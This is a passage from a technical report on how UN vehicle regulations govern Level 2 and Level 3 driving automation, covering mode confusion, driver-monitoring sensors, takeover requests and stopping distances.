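A driver without her hands on the wheel needs longer to respond, and the amended rules make some allowance for this. If the system detects a boundary ahead at which she will need to hold the wheel, it must ask her to do so at least five seconds before the car gets there. If it detects the boundary later than that, it must instruct her to take over the steering at once, unless it can keep steering until her hands are back on the wheel. The manufacturer must show that such late cases are controllable, and may not normally assume that she can respond and grip the wheel in less than one second. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in that time. The one-second minimum is not generous compared with the 1.4 seconds in the bend.

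The same amendments let a system start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without asking for confirmation. It may do so only on a motorway, only for a justifiable reason, and only after giving the driver enough time to reject the manoeuvre or take over. It may not start one within seven seconds of warning her to look at the road, or while it is withholding hands-on requests, which lets her take her hands off the wheel.

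That restriction is a reasonable safeguard, but it creates two versions of Level 2 that place different demands on the driver. In one, she holds the wheel and the car may change lanes unless she objects. In the other, she may let go, and the car changes lanes only if she starts or confirms the change. UNECE requires the display to show clearly whether hands-on requests are suspended and whether the car might start manoeuvres automatically in the current mode. A picture of a steering wheel without hands may be used to show that the requests are suspended, as long as the display does not actively encourage her to let go.

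The amended rules also make braking more complicated, because the speed control may resume without any action from the driver if her braking reduced the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. That is an average deceleration of about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. UNECE's definition of an imminent collision starts at 5 metres per second squared. Most everyday braking would therefore allow the speed control to resume, and the car may then accelerate gradually back to its current maximum speed.

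The second series goes further, and the contracting parties adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the earlier discussion, in which Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the extensions to hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the task force answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains the frequent amendments but is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough.

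In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council argues for prohibiting both functions at Level 2 until there is scientific agreement on their safety. However, the amended rules require closer monitoring of the driver's eyes during hands-free driving, and a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is watching the road. Neither argument addresses the driver who is watching the road but has misunderstood which version of the system is on.

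### "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?"

Pilots were losing track of modes decades before drivers were. In the early 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Typing a word with caps lock on is a harmless example.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one leading explanation is that the pilots entered the intended descent angle while the autopilot was in the wrong mode. The same dial controlled both descent angle and descent rate. In one mode, an entry of "33" set the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the other, it meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as the crew would have intended.

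Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that newer automation had changed the problem of keeping track of modes. A simple machine changes mode only when its operator tells it to, so an operator who remembers her own actions can work out which mode it is in. The flight computers of the 1980s and 1990s could also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft from flying too fast. Pilots therefore had to remember what they had pressed and also keep track of what the computer had done since.

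They also expected the typical error to shift from doing something wrong with a simple machine to failing to do something with a more independent one, because the operator has not noticed that the machine has stopped doing it or has started doing something else. Such omissions are harder to catch because a wrong action produces a response that may surprise the person who made it, whereas an omission produces nothing noticeable until the aircraft or car is visibly off course.

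Twelve years later Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) measured where pilots looked, in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indicators that showed which mode the automation was in. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and frequently missed changes that the automation made. Some looked at the indicator but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft.

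The pilots were trained professionals whose job included monitoring that display. Drivers, who learn about their cars from a salesperson or by trial and error, are unlikely to do better. But cars have fewer modes than a 747, and a driver who looks at the road gets quick feedback from the car's position in the lane.

### How it happens in cars

Trimble, Bishop and colleagues (2014) warned in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* that a driver who moves from active control to passive monitoring may become less able to detect changes in the system's state. In *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) listed mode confusion among the problems that partial automation would inevitably bring.

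The regulation's mode logic allows drivers to lose track of the mode in several ways. The most obvious is the partial drop-out, as at the roadworks, where speed control continues without steering support. Everything the driver can feel through the seat and pedals suggests that the system is working. On a straight road the car may hold its course for some seconds with nobody steering, so its position in the lane gives her no early clue either, and the silent notice is the only sign that steering support has stopped.

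A driver can also lose track of the mode by overriding the system accidentally. Suppose she shifts in her seat and her knee nudges the wheel. The steering support gives way, as it should, but unlike a driver who overrides it deliberately, she does not know that she is now steering. If the support fails to return, she may believe that it is still on.

A driver can also be wrong about the mode from the start. She may press the button on a slip road, take the click of the switch as confirmation and relax her grip, when the system has detected no lane lines and has gone into stand-by. Under the regulation the system still counts as on, and the dashboard symbol may differ from the active one only in colour. UNECE requires a notice if she tries to switch on a feature that has failed, but if the feature is only outside its boundaries, she has to rely on the status display.

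Finally, in a car with two levels of automation, the driver may mistake Level 2 for Level 3. UNECE therefore requires the overall status indication of a Level 2 system to be unmistakably different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. Hands-free driving makes this requirement harder to meet in practice. Taking the hands off the wheel used to be a rough sign that the car was in charge, but now a driver can do so and still be fully responsible for watching the road.

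Thinking the system is on when it is off is more dangerous than the reverse, because the driver may not discover the error until the car hits a crash barrier. A driver who thinks the system is off when it is on will usually find out quickly, when the wheel resists her or the car brakes unexpectedly.

### How often drivers misjudge the mode

The evidence that drivers make these mistakes is good. The evidence on how often they make them is much weaker.

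One of the more direct tests is *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability* (Mueller et al., 2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with its Level 2 system in use. Half had first received brief training on the dashboard symbols. Most participants could tell when the car was adjusting its speed, but most of those without training struggled to recognise that lane centring was inactive. The trained group did better on this but often could not explain why the support had stopped.

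This is the partial drop-out, and the participants had little to do except look at the display. A driver who also had to watch traffic would presumably do worse, but she would have cues that a video cannot give, such as the feel of the wheel. The result therefore measures how clear the display was, not how often drivers are confused on the road.

Studies on real roads provide richer observations but have small samples. Mica Endsley (2017), a leading researcher on situation awareness, recorded six months of driving her own car in *Autonomous Driving Systems: A Preliminary Naturalistic Study of the Tesla Model S*. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, gaps in training and a tendency to become distracted. If an expert who was taking notes lost track of the mode, ordinary owners very likely do too, but a study of one driver can't show how often this happens.

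In *Impact of interface design on drivers' behavior in partially automated cars*, Noé Monsaingeon and colleagues (2021) compared two dashboard designs in an on-road experiment. They tracked the drivers' eyes, questioned them as they drove and recorded their comments. Both designs caused mode confusions.

Some confusion is about what a system permits, not whether it is on. Eric Teoh (*What's in a name?*, 2020) surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems, identifying each only by its brand name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Respondents did not need to own the cars, so these figures describe expectations, but drivers bring their expectations to the first trip. UNECE forbids manufacturers to describe a system in ways that mislead customers about its limits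 or level of automation.

None of these studies gives a rate of mode errors per hour or per mile of ordinary driving, which is the number a regulator would most want. That rate depends on how often the mode changes and how often drivers miss the change. Mode changes may be frequent. The American Automobile Association reported in 2020 that cars with Level 2 systems had a problem every eight miles on average over some 4,000 miles on public roads. It found that most of the problems involved lane keeping and that the systems often disengaged with little notice.

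Even a low rate of misses would add up. Suppose the steering support drops out four times on each commute, and the driver notices 98% of the time. Over 450 commutes in a year, she would experience 1,800 drop-outs and miss 36 of them. Most of those would end harmlessly, on a straight road or when the support came back. The number that did not would depend on how long each one lasted and the shape of the road during that time, so nobody can work it out from the share of people who misunderstand an icon.

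### Displays, sounds, training and fewer modes

The most common remedy is a better display, and some evidence suggests that what it shows matters. Neville Stanton, Alain Dunoyer and Adam Leatherland (2011), in *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers using Stop & Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested three ways of showing drivers what the system had detected: a plain icon, a flashing icon and a picture of what the radar was picking up. Drivers correctly identified more changes with the radar picture than with either icon, but it also raised their workload. The test covered only speed control, but the principle also applies to steering, since a picture of the detected lane lines shows the driver both that the steering has stopped and why.

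A purely visual remedy helps only those who look at it, as the 747 pilots showed, and the driver of a supervised system is supposed to be looking at the road. In the on-road comparison by Monsaingeon and colleagues, a design that used several senses and showed the car in its surroundings helped drivers understand what the system was doing, but it was more visually distracting than the traditional design.

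Sound can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, so it is the natural remedy when steering support drops out silently. Monsaingeon and colleagues favoured interfaces that use several senses, but wanted long-term studies of sounds that announce the level of automation. Their caution is justified, because a chime for every change may be useful in a one-hour experiment but intolerable after a few weeks, particularly in a car whose steering support comes and goes with the quality of the lane markings. Drivers who stop noticing the chime will again miss the loss of support. Sounding it only when support is lost, and not when it returns, would halve the number of chimes and keep the more important ones.

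Distinct controls should help with false activation. UNECE asks for controls that a driver can tell apart by features such as size, shape, colour or position, though it does not ban controls with several functions. The Strasbourg dial shows the danger of a shared control. But none of the driving studies above tested the controls separately from the display, so the support for this remedy comes mostly from common sense and experience in aviation.

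In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, training measurably helped drivers, at least in recognising that lane centring was inactive. Work by Heikoop and Hagenzieker suggests why such training is needed. They counted 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 kinds of knowledge for unfamiliar situations that a newly licensed European driver should have. They argue that assistance systems take over some of the skills and rules but add more knowledge than they remove, including knowledge of how the work is divided between driver and car. Basic driving courses did not cover this division when they wrote. UNECE requires manufacturers to publish free explanations of the modes and the transitions between them, and under the amended rules a car that starts its own manoeuvres must regularly ask drivers to confirm that they have read and understood the material. Such confirmation is weak evidence of understanding,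 and UNECE acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that anyone reads and understands the explanations.

The remaining option is to have fewer modes. A manufacturer could make steering support and speed control switch off together. The driver would then notice the loss of steering because the car also began to slow down. The drawback is that a worn lane line would switch off speed control even when it was working well, and slowing unexpectedly in fast traffic is also dangerous. Fjollë Novakazi and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of What?*, give this approach some indirect support. They interviewed 20 people who had experienced two levels of automation in real traffic, in a car where a hidden human driver played the part of the system. The participants described the systems in terms of the road, the car's abilities and what they had to do, which suggests that a new mode is worth having only if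 it changes one of these in a way the driver can see.

The regulation, by contrast, has made it harder for drivers to predict what the car will do after they brake. Under the original version, a driver who braked could rely on the car not to speed up again until she told it to. Now she would need to know which version of the regulation her car was approved under, whether its maker had used the new exception, and how hard she had just pressed the pedal.

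## How the car judges whether the driver is ready

Cars monitor the driver for signs that she is supervising at Level 2, or could take over at Level 3. If she is watching the road, she can still prevent a crash even after losing track of the mode. At Level 3 she may be reading, but she can still take over if she is awake and in her seat. The equipment doesn't measure readiness directly, so software infers it from her hands, eyes, posture and sometimes pulse.

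### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering column | Small twisting forces from hands on the wheel | Misses a light grip on a straight road; a hanging weight can imitate a hand |
| Touch sensor in the rim | The change in an electric field when a hand is close | Cannot distinguish a driver who is watching from one who is reading |
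| Camera: gaze | Where the eyes point | Some glasses and reflections hide the pupils |
| Camera: head pose | How far the head is turned, tipped or tilted | The eyes can move while the head stays still |
| Camera: eyelids | How often and how long the eyes close | Looking down at a lap can resemble closed eyes |
| Seat and belt sensors | Whether someone is in the seat with the belt fastened | A sleeping driver passes |
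| Heart-rate sensor | Pulse, and the variation between beats | Many things besides driving change the pulse |

The camera usually works in infrared, so it can operate at night without dazzling the driver. The version now compulsory in new EU cars monitors both head and eye movements, according to the Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring (2026). Heart-rate sensors are still mostly a research tool. In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) doubt that systems that rely on body-worn sensors could scale up to real roads.

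### From signal to verdict

Suppose the commuter looks down at a text message while her Level 2 system is steering. The camera takes 30 pictures a second. In each one, software finds her pupils and calculates the direction of her gaze, say 35 degrees below the road. It matches that direction to a zone of the cabin, in this case her lap, and starts a timer. If the timer reaches its limit before she looks up, the system classes her as disengaged and warns her.

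Every step can introduce errors. Reflections on the driver's glasses may distort the measured angle, and if she slouches, the system may assign a glance at the mirror to the wrong zone. A time limit that is harmless on an empty motorway may be far too long behind a braking lorry.

UNECE requires the manufacturer to decide and specify which areas count as watching the road, and when. A side window might count during a lane change, for example, but the dashboard and instrument panel never do. The symbol that shows whether steering support is on is often there, so the monitoring system treats a driver who checks the mode, as she should, as looking away from the road. A brief check will not trigger a warning, but trying to work out what an unfamiliar icon means might.

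### The attention test at Level 2

UNECE requires a Level 2 system to monitor hands and eyes separately. Under the original version of Regulation 171, if a driver travelling faster than 10 km/h lets go of the wheel, the system must issue a request to hold it no more than five seconds later, or ten if it can confirm that she is still watching the road. If she ignores the request for another ten seconds, the car must add a sound or vibration. Where the amended rules allow hands-free driving, the system relies mainly on her eyes to judge whether she is ready.

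The table shows what happens when a driver looks away from the road at 130 km/h and never looks back, and the car takes as long to respond as the original version allows.

| Seconds since she looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask her to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 | Tell her to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, at once | 469 m |
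| 18 | Start the function that brings the car to a stop | 650 m |

The last limit falls at 18 seconds because it is set ten seconds after the first escalated request. By then the driver has travelled about 650 metres without looking, and the car has only begun to stop. This is the worst case under the original version of the rules, since manufacturers may warn sooner or skip stages, and the amended rules require an earlier warning at higher speeds. The system continues to steer and brake for whatever it detects, but nobody would catch what it misses during those 18 seconds.

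The warning sequence stops when the driver looks up. UNECE lets a system treat her as re-engaged once her gaze has returned for a sufficient time, which must be at least 0.2 seconds. If a system used that minimum and had no other safeguard, a driver could repeatedly read for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 seconds without ever getting a warning. Her eyes would be on the road 4% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road or by warning the driver immediately, but it does not set a maximum number of glances.

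If the driver's disengagement triggers the stopping function more than once, the manufacturer must ensure that the system becomes unavailable until the driver next starts the car.

### The availability test at Level 3

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. At this level, looking away from the road does not count as evidence that the driver is unready. A driver absorbed in her messages could therefore pass this test, although she would fail the one for Level 2.

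The system first checks that the driver is present. It must issue a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It then checks that the driver is available, and must assume not unless at least two separate signs have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of these signs are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver operates.

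If the car no longer detects the signs that the driver is ready, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. The same procedure applies if the system can monitor fewer than two signs, for example because a newspaper is blocking the camera. China's new mandatory standard also requires driver monitoring at Level 3.

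Suppose a driver blinks, shifts in her seat and then falls asleep. For the next 30 seconds, the system could still count both movements as signs that she is available. The warning could last another 15 seconds, so the takeover request might come 45 seconds after she fell asleep, when a car at 130 km/h would have travelled 1.6 kilometres. A system that detects her closed eyes may react much sooner, since UNECE allows it to class her as unavailable at any time. The delay is also less alarming than an 18-second delay at Level 2, because the Level 3 system is responsible for watching the road. The danger is that the car reaches a system boundary during those 45 seconds and has to request a takeover from a sleeping driver.

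The test is stricter when the driver takes the wheel in response to a takeover request. Holding the wheel then switches the system off only if the system also confirms that she is attentive. UNECE accepts any one of three signs: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or her head movements are mainly directed towards driving. This should prevent her from ending the automation by grabbing the wheel while still reading, though she can also end it by steering firmly.

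Monitoring restricts what the driver can do while the car drives itself. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021), in *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, point out that a camera can monitor drowsiness continuously only if it can see the driver's eyes. They also found that automated driving is likely to make people drowsy and that a secondary task may help to keep them alert. Reading a book might therefore keep the driver awake but prevent the camera from seeing her eyes.

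### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A driver who stares at the lorry ahead while lost in thought passes every gaze test described above. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

Huysamen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier. They wanted a Level 3 or 4 car to monitor whether the driver was present, awake and attentive, what else she was doing, and whether she had suddenly fallen ill. The technology of the time could not monitor drowsiness, cognitive attention or secondary tasks continuously and reliably. Cameras and software have improved since, but a camera that tracks gaze more accurately still doesn't show what the driver has taken in.

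Gaze is still worth monitoring, because a driver who has been looking at her lap for five seconds has almost certainly missed something. Looking at the road for five seconds is much weaker evidence that she has noticed what was on it.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several signals from the body could avoid this problem. The study put 38 drivers, aged 28 on average, in a high-fidelity simulator. While the car drove itself, they did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. They then heard a spoken request to take over, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road or because a stopped or crashed vehicle was blocking a lane. Each driver went through all six combinations of activity and hazard.

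The time drivers took to get clear of a hazard depended far more on the hazard than on the secondary task. With no secondary task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first control input to get clear of the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to get clear of the vehicle. Conversation and the memory task changed these times by less than a second. Neither the task nor the hazard had an overall effect on heart-rate variability. Drivers had fewer brief rises in sweating, which normally indicate mental effort, during the tasks than when they only watched, though the rate per minute did not differ significantly. They also rated the drives with the memory task as less demanding than those without it.

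Azimi and colleagues suggest that passively watching an automated car is demanding in its own way. If so, a rule that treats calm skin readings as a sign of readiness could rate a chatting driver as more ready than one monitoring the road. The experiment doesn't show that phones are harmless, because neither task required drivers to look away. Drivers also always met the pedestrian before the blocked lane, so practice may explain part of the difference between the hazards. Even so, a sensor pointed only at the driver cannot detect whether the hazard ahead is a parked car or a pedestrian who might step either way.

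### Models that predict the takeover

Some researchers have tried to predict how a driver will take over, rather than classify the driver's present state. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) used data from 17 of the 20 people, aged 18 to 30, recruited for a basic simulator with a 30-inch screen. The participants talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic while the car drove. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin response, and answered questions about stress and workload beforehand. A neural network combined all this with data from the car over the ten seconds before each takeover event.

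The network was 96% accurate at predicting whether the driver would take over at all. It was 93% accurate at predicting whether she would take less than 2.6 seconds, between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds, or longer, and 83% accurate at predicting which of three quality classes the takeover would fall into. "Quality" meant how far the car moved sideways while avoiding an obstacle. A car that moved too little stayed in the blocked lane, and one that moved too far risked hitting other traffic.

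Pakdamanian and colleagues report impressive accuracy, but their roughly two million observations come from only 765 takeover events, 45 for each of 17 people. Drivers took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel, which is easier to record than the first real steering movement. An older type of model came within a percentage point of the neural network at predicting takeover quality, so the network added little there.

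Pakdamanian and colleagues kept each driver's data in a single group during cross-validation, so the model did not learn from the people it was tested on. This is some evidence that the model works for new drivers, at least young ones. There is much less evidence that it works in new scenes, and the researchers concede that performance might change with more scenarios or on real roads. They would also leave out the questionnaires in a version for road use. They hope that a car could use such predictions to decide when to warn the driver or ask her to take over.

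Rezaei and Azarmi filmed 30 drivers in the University of Leeds simulator instead of using wearable sensors. Three cameras covered the face, the hands and the whole body, and 540 clips were selected from each. Two experts judged whether the driver was ready at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a takeover request. Their full model agreed with the experts about 95% of the time. Agreement was 43% using head angles alone, 69% using hand position alone and 71% using body posture alone, which suggests that a system that tracks only the head misses many signs of whether the driver is ready.

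The model learned to imitate the readiness judgements of two experts who watched the same videos, and nobody checked its answers against how well the drivers went on to steer. Rezaei and Azarmi also do not report keeping each driver's clips together when dividing them between training and testing. If clips of the same driver appeared in both sets, the model may have recognised familiar people, and the 95% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on new drivers.

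Even a reliable prediction of takeover time doesn't show how well the driver will take over. *Driver-WM* (2026) points out that of two drivers with the same predicted time, one may regain control smoothly while the other hesitates or oversteers. It proposes simulating how the driver's posture, hand movements and attention respond to events outside the car. The car could then compare, for example, the driver's probable reactions to gentle and hard braking. Predicting these reactions is more useful than judging whether the driver is "ready", but it is also harder.

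### False alarms, evasion and privacy

An accurate monitor can still give many false alarms if drivers are ready most of the time. Suppose a monitor is right in 96% of checks, whether or not the driver is ready, and the driver is unready in 50 of 1,000 checks. The monitor detects 48 of those 50 cases, but it also gives a false alarm in 38 of the 950 checks when the driver is ready, so 44% of its alarms are false. A driver who gets this many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms or look for a way to switch the monitoring off.

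Remedies such as waiting longer or requiring a second sign also delay the response to real inattention, the same trade-off as with other triggers. UNECE does a little of both by allowing extra time before a hands-on request if the driver's eyes are on the road. Defining the relevant zones better also helps.

Some drivers defeat the monitoring. A weight on the steering wheel can register on a torque sensor as a driver's hand, and in 2018 NHTSA told the maker of one such device, sold for use in Teslas, to stop selling it. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes makes this trick much less useful, because the driver must also look at the road. UNECE requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and combining hand and eye checks is an obvious way to do so.

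The camera raises privacy concerns. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) calls it the most contentious of the new EU requirements, with safety researchers welcoming it and privacy advocates wary of it. The main reply to the privacy concerns is that the system can analyse images briefly to warn the driver, without storing them. The 2019 EU regulation behind the requirement prohibits these systems from continuously recording the driver or passing the data to third parties, and requires the data to be deleted immediately after processing. Developers can also train software on data that stays in each car, a method called federated learning.

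Even with these protections, the car still records some of the driver's behaviour. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must log each takeover request with its date, time and reason, which may be that the driver was unavailable or had unfastened her belt. National law determines who may see the log. The log is worth keeping because it can help establish whether the driver or the system was driving before a crash, but the driver should know that it exists.

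### The EU mandate and independent ratings

Driver monitoring now extends beyond cars that steer themselves. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists a distraction warning among the systems that all new cars and vans must have from 7 July 2026. New vehicle types had needed one since July 2024. Norman (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars*, reports that the rule also covers lorries and buses.

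According to Internet Info Agency's *EU Mandates Driver Distraction Warning Systems in All New Cars from 2026* (2026), the distraction warning comes after the driver's eyes have been off the road for more than 3.5 seconds. The original Level 2 rules allowed five seconds. A driver steering by hand could therefore get an earlier warning than those rules required for a driver whose car was steering for her. The difference is partly reasonable, because a car without steering support may leave its lane within seconds. However, the distraction system does not have to stop the car if the driver ignores the warning.

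Countries outside the EU may adopt similar rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation No. 183, which is modelled on the EU's regulation, at its March 2026 session.

Rating organisations can ask for more than the legal minimum. Rezaei and Azarmi note that Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, has since 2020 considered awarding points for detecting inattention, distraction or drowsiness. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its criteria included how each system monitored the driver, how it gave warnings and what it did if the driver failed to respond. Of the 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable, and none earned the top rating of good. The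 ratings measure how far the designs fell short of the Institute's criteria, not how many crashes a better-rated system would prevent.

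## The takeover request at Level 3, second by second

For a handover to work, the car must request a takeover in time and keep driving until the driver responds. UNECE Regulation 157 sets out the sequence from the takeover request until the driver has control or the car has stopped. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 extend it to 130 km/h.

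### What prompts a request

Suppose the commuter is watching a film on the car's built-in screen while the Level 3 system drives her along a motorway at 130 km/h. Her exit is a planned event because it was known when she switched the system on. The system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit if she never responds. Unplanned events can't be known beforehand but are likely to happen sooner or later. UNECE's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects the event.

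The system must also issue a takeover request immediately if it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements. It also issues one if the driver fails the availability checks, leaves her seat or unbuckles her belt, or if there is a collision.

The driver can also trigger a takeover request, perhaps without meaning to. If she presses the brake or accelerator beyond a set threshold, or switches on the indicator, the system must issue one. This is sensible because she may want to drive or may just have stretched her leg, and her response to the request can show which while the system is still steering.

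### The first ten seconds

The request starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the light that indicates automated driving must change, for example by flashing or turning a different colour. The car must suspend the film at the same moment, which removes a distraction and alerts a driver who was looking at nothing else. The rule covers only the car's own displays, so it does not apply to a paperback or a phone in her hand.

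The system keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless it has to, for example because something is blocking the road. The driver can't dismiss the request. It ends only when she switches the system off by taking over or when the minimum risk manoeuvre starts.

If the driver has not taken over, the warning must escalate within four seconds of the request and include a vibration unless the car is stationary. The minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop, normally must not begin until at least ten seconds after the request, and manufacturers can allow longer. The table shows the shortest normal sequence at 130 km/h, assuming the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared.

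| Seconds since the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warning starts and the car's screens suspend entertainment | 0 m |
| 4 | Latest time for the warning to escalate | 144 m |
| 10 | Earliest normal start of the minimum risk manoeuvre; hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| 13 | Earliest normal start of a lane change to reach a safer stopping place | 451 m |
| 19 | Car stops | 524 m |

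### What counts as taking over

During a takeover request, the simplest way for the driver to take over is to hold the wheel and look at the road. The system switches off once it detects her grip and confirms that she is attentive, using the gaze and head checks described earlier. She can also override it by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. The button that switches the system on also switches it off, but the design must guard against accidental presses, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that she has control of the steering.

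All these methods require her to be in control of the wheel. If she brakes with her hands in her lap, the car slows down, but the system keeps steering and asks her to take over. If braking alone switched the system off, a startled driver could stamp on the pedal and be in a fast-moving car that nobody was steering.

The system also has to filter out accidental steering. UNECE requires a threshold based on both force and duration. This threshold must vary with factors that include signs of the driver's attention. A manufacturer could require a longer or harder push from a driver who is looking at her lap than from one who is watching the road. But a camera may fail to detect that a driver is attentive, perhaps because she is wearing sunglasses. Holding the wheel would then not be enough, and she would have to steer more firmly or use the button.

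In an emergency, the system may briefly keep control against the driver's wishes. It may weaken or block an input that would create an imminent risk of collision, such as a swerve into an occupied lane, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. UNECE treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not avoid it, which gives a value to the "authority threshold" that Muslim and Itoh left open.

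### Why the car must return to manual driving

As under the Level 2 rules, when the system switches off, the car may not automatically change to any function that continuously steers or controls speed. The driver must switch on any Level 2 assistance separately.

Mode confusion is the best argument for switching to manual driving rather than to Level 2. If the car dropped to Level 2, the driver might touch the wheel, feel that everything was under control and go back to her book. In manual driving, she should quickly notice that she has to drive, because the car drifts or slows down.

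The drawback is that all the work returns at once, when she may still be working out what is around her. To soften the change, UNECE allows a corrective steering function to stay on for a while and gradually reduce its help. Emergency braking and stability control also stay on. A December 2025 proposal by Germany and the UK, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would go further and let automated systems fall back to assisted driving under the newer UN rules. That would make the handover less abrupt, but the display would have to show very clearly that the driver was supervising again.

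### When nobody takes over

When the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, the hazard lights come on and the warning to the driver becomes more urgent, for example by showing moving hands and a flashing red steering wheel. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder very briefly to jolt the driver into responding.

The system must choose the stopping place that minimises risk in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. UNECE allows a system to operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A slower system, such as a traffic-jam feature, need not be able to change lanes, so it may stop in its current lane.

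The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Once it stops, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on and the car does not move again without manual input. She cannot use the Level 3 system again until she restarts the car.

After a severe failure, the system may skip the ten-second wait, start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. UNECE's examples of severe vehicle failures include loss of the power supply, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A failure of the driving system itself counts as severe only if it is very improbable and affects safety, like the loss of an essential electronic control unit. The loss of a single sensor does not normally qualify, so the driver should still get the ten seconds.

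UNECE accepts that the system may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements after a severe failure, though the system must still aim to make a safe handover possible. The driver may therefore get the least warning when the car is least able to help, and the regulation relies on such failures being rare.

### Why the car cannot wait for the driver

The ten-second request looks generous until one compares it with how far ahead the car must be able to see. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The distance it then needs to stop is

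stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 m

The car travels 524 metres during the whole sequence. UNECE requires a system approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds.

| | At 130 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 361 m | 167 m |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 163 m | 35 m |
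| Total | 524 m | 201 m |
| Required forward detection range | 150 m | 46 m |
| Time to cover that range | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Distance to stop at 5 m/s² | 130 m | 28 m |

Suppose a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane, and the system detects it at 150 metres. If the system only issued a takeover request and kept its speed, the lorry would be six metres away when the warning had to escalate. Even if the car braked at 4 metres per second squared from the moment of detection, it would hit the lorry at about 37 km/h.

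UNECE based the required ranges on harder braking, at 5 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h stops in 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or just over half a second, for the system to recognise the obstacle and start braking. That may be enough time for a computer, but a driver who has to put down a book and find the wheel needs longer.

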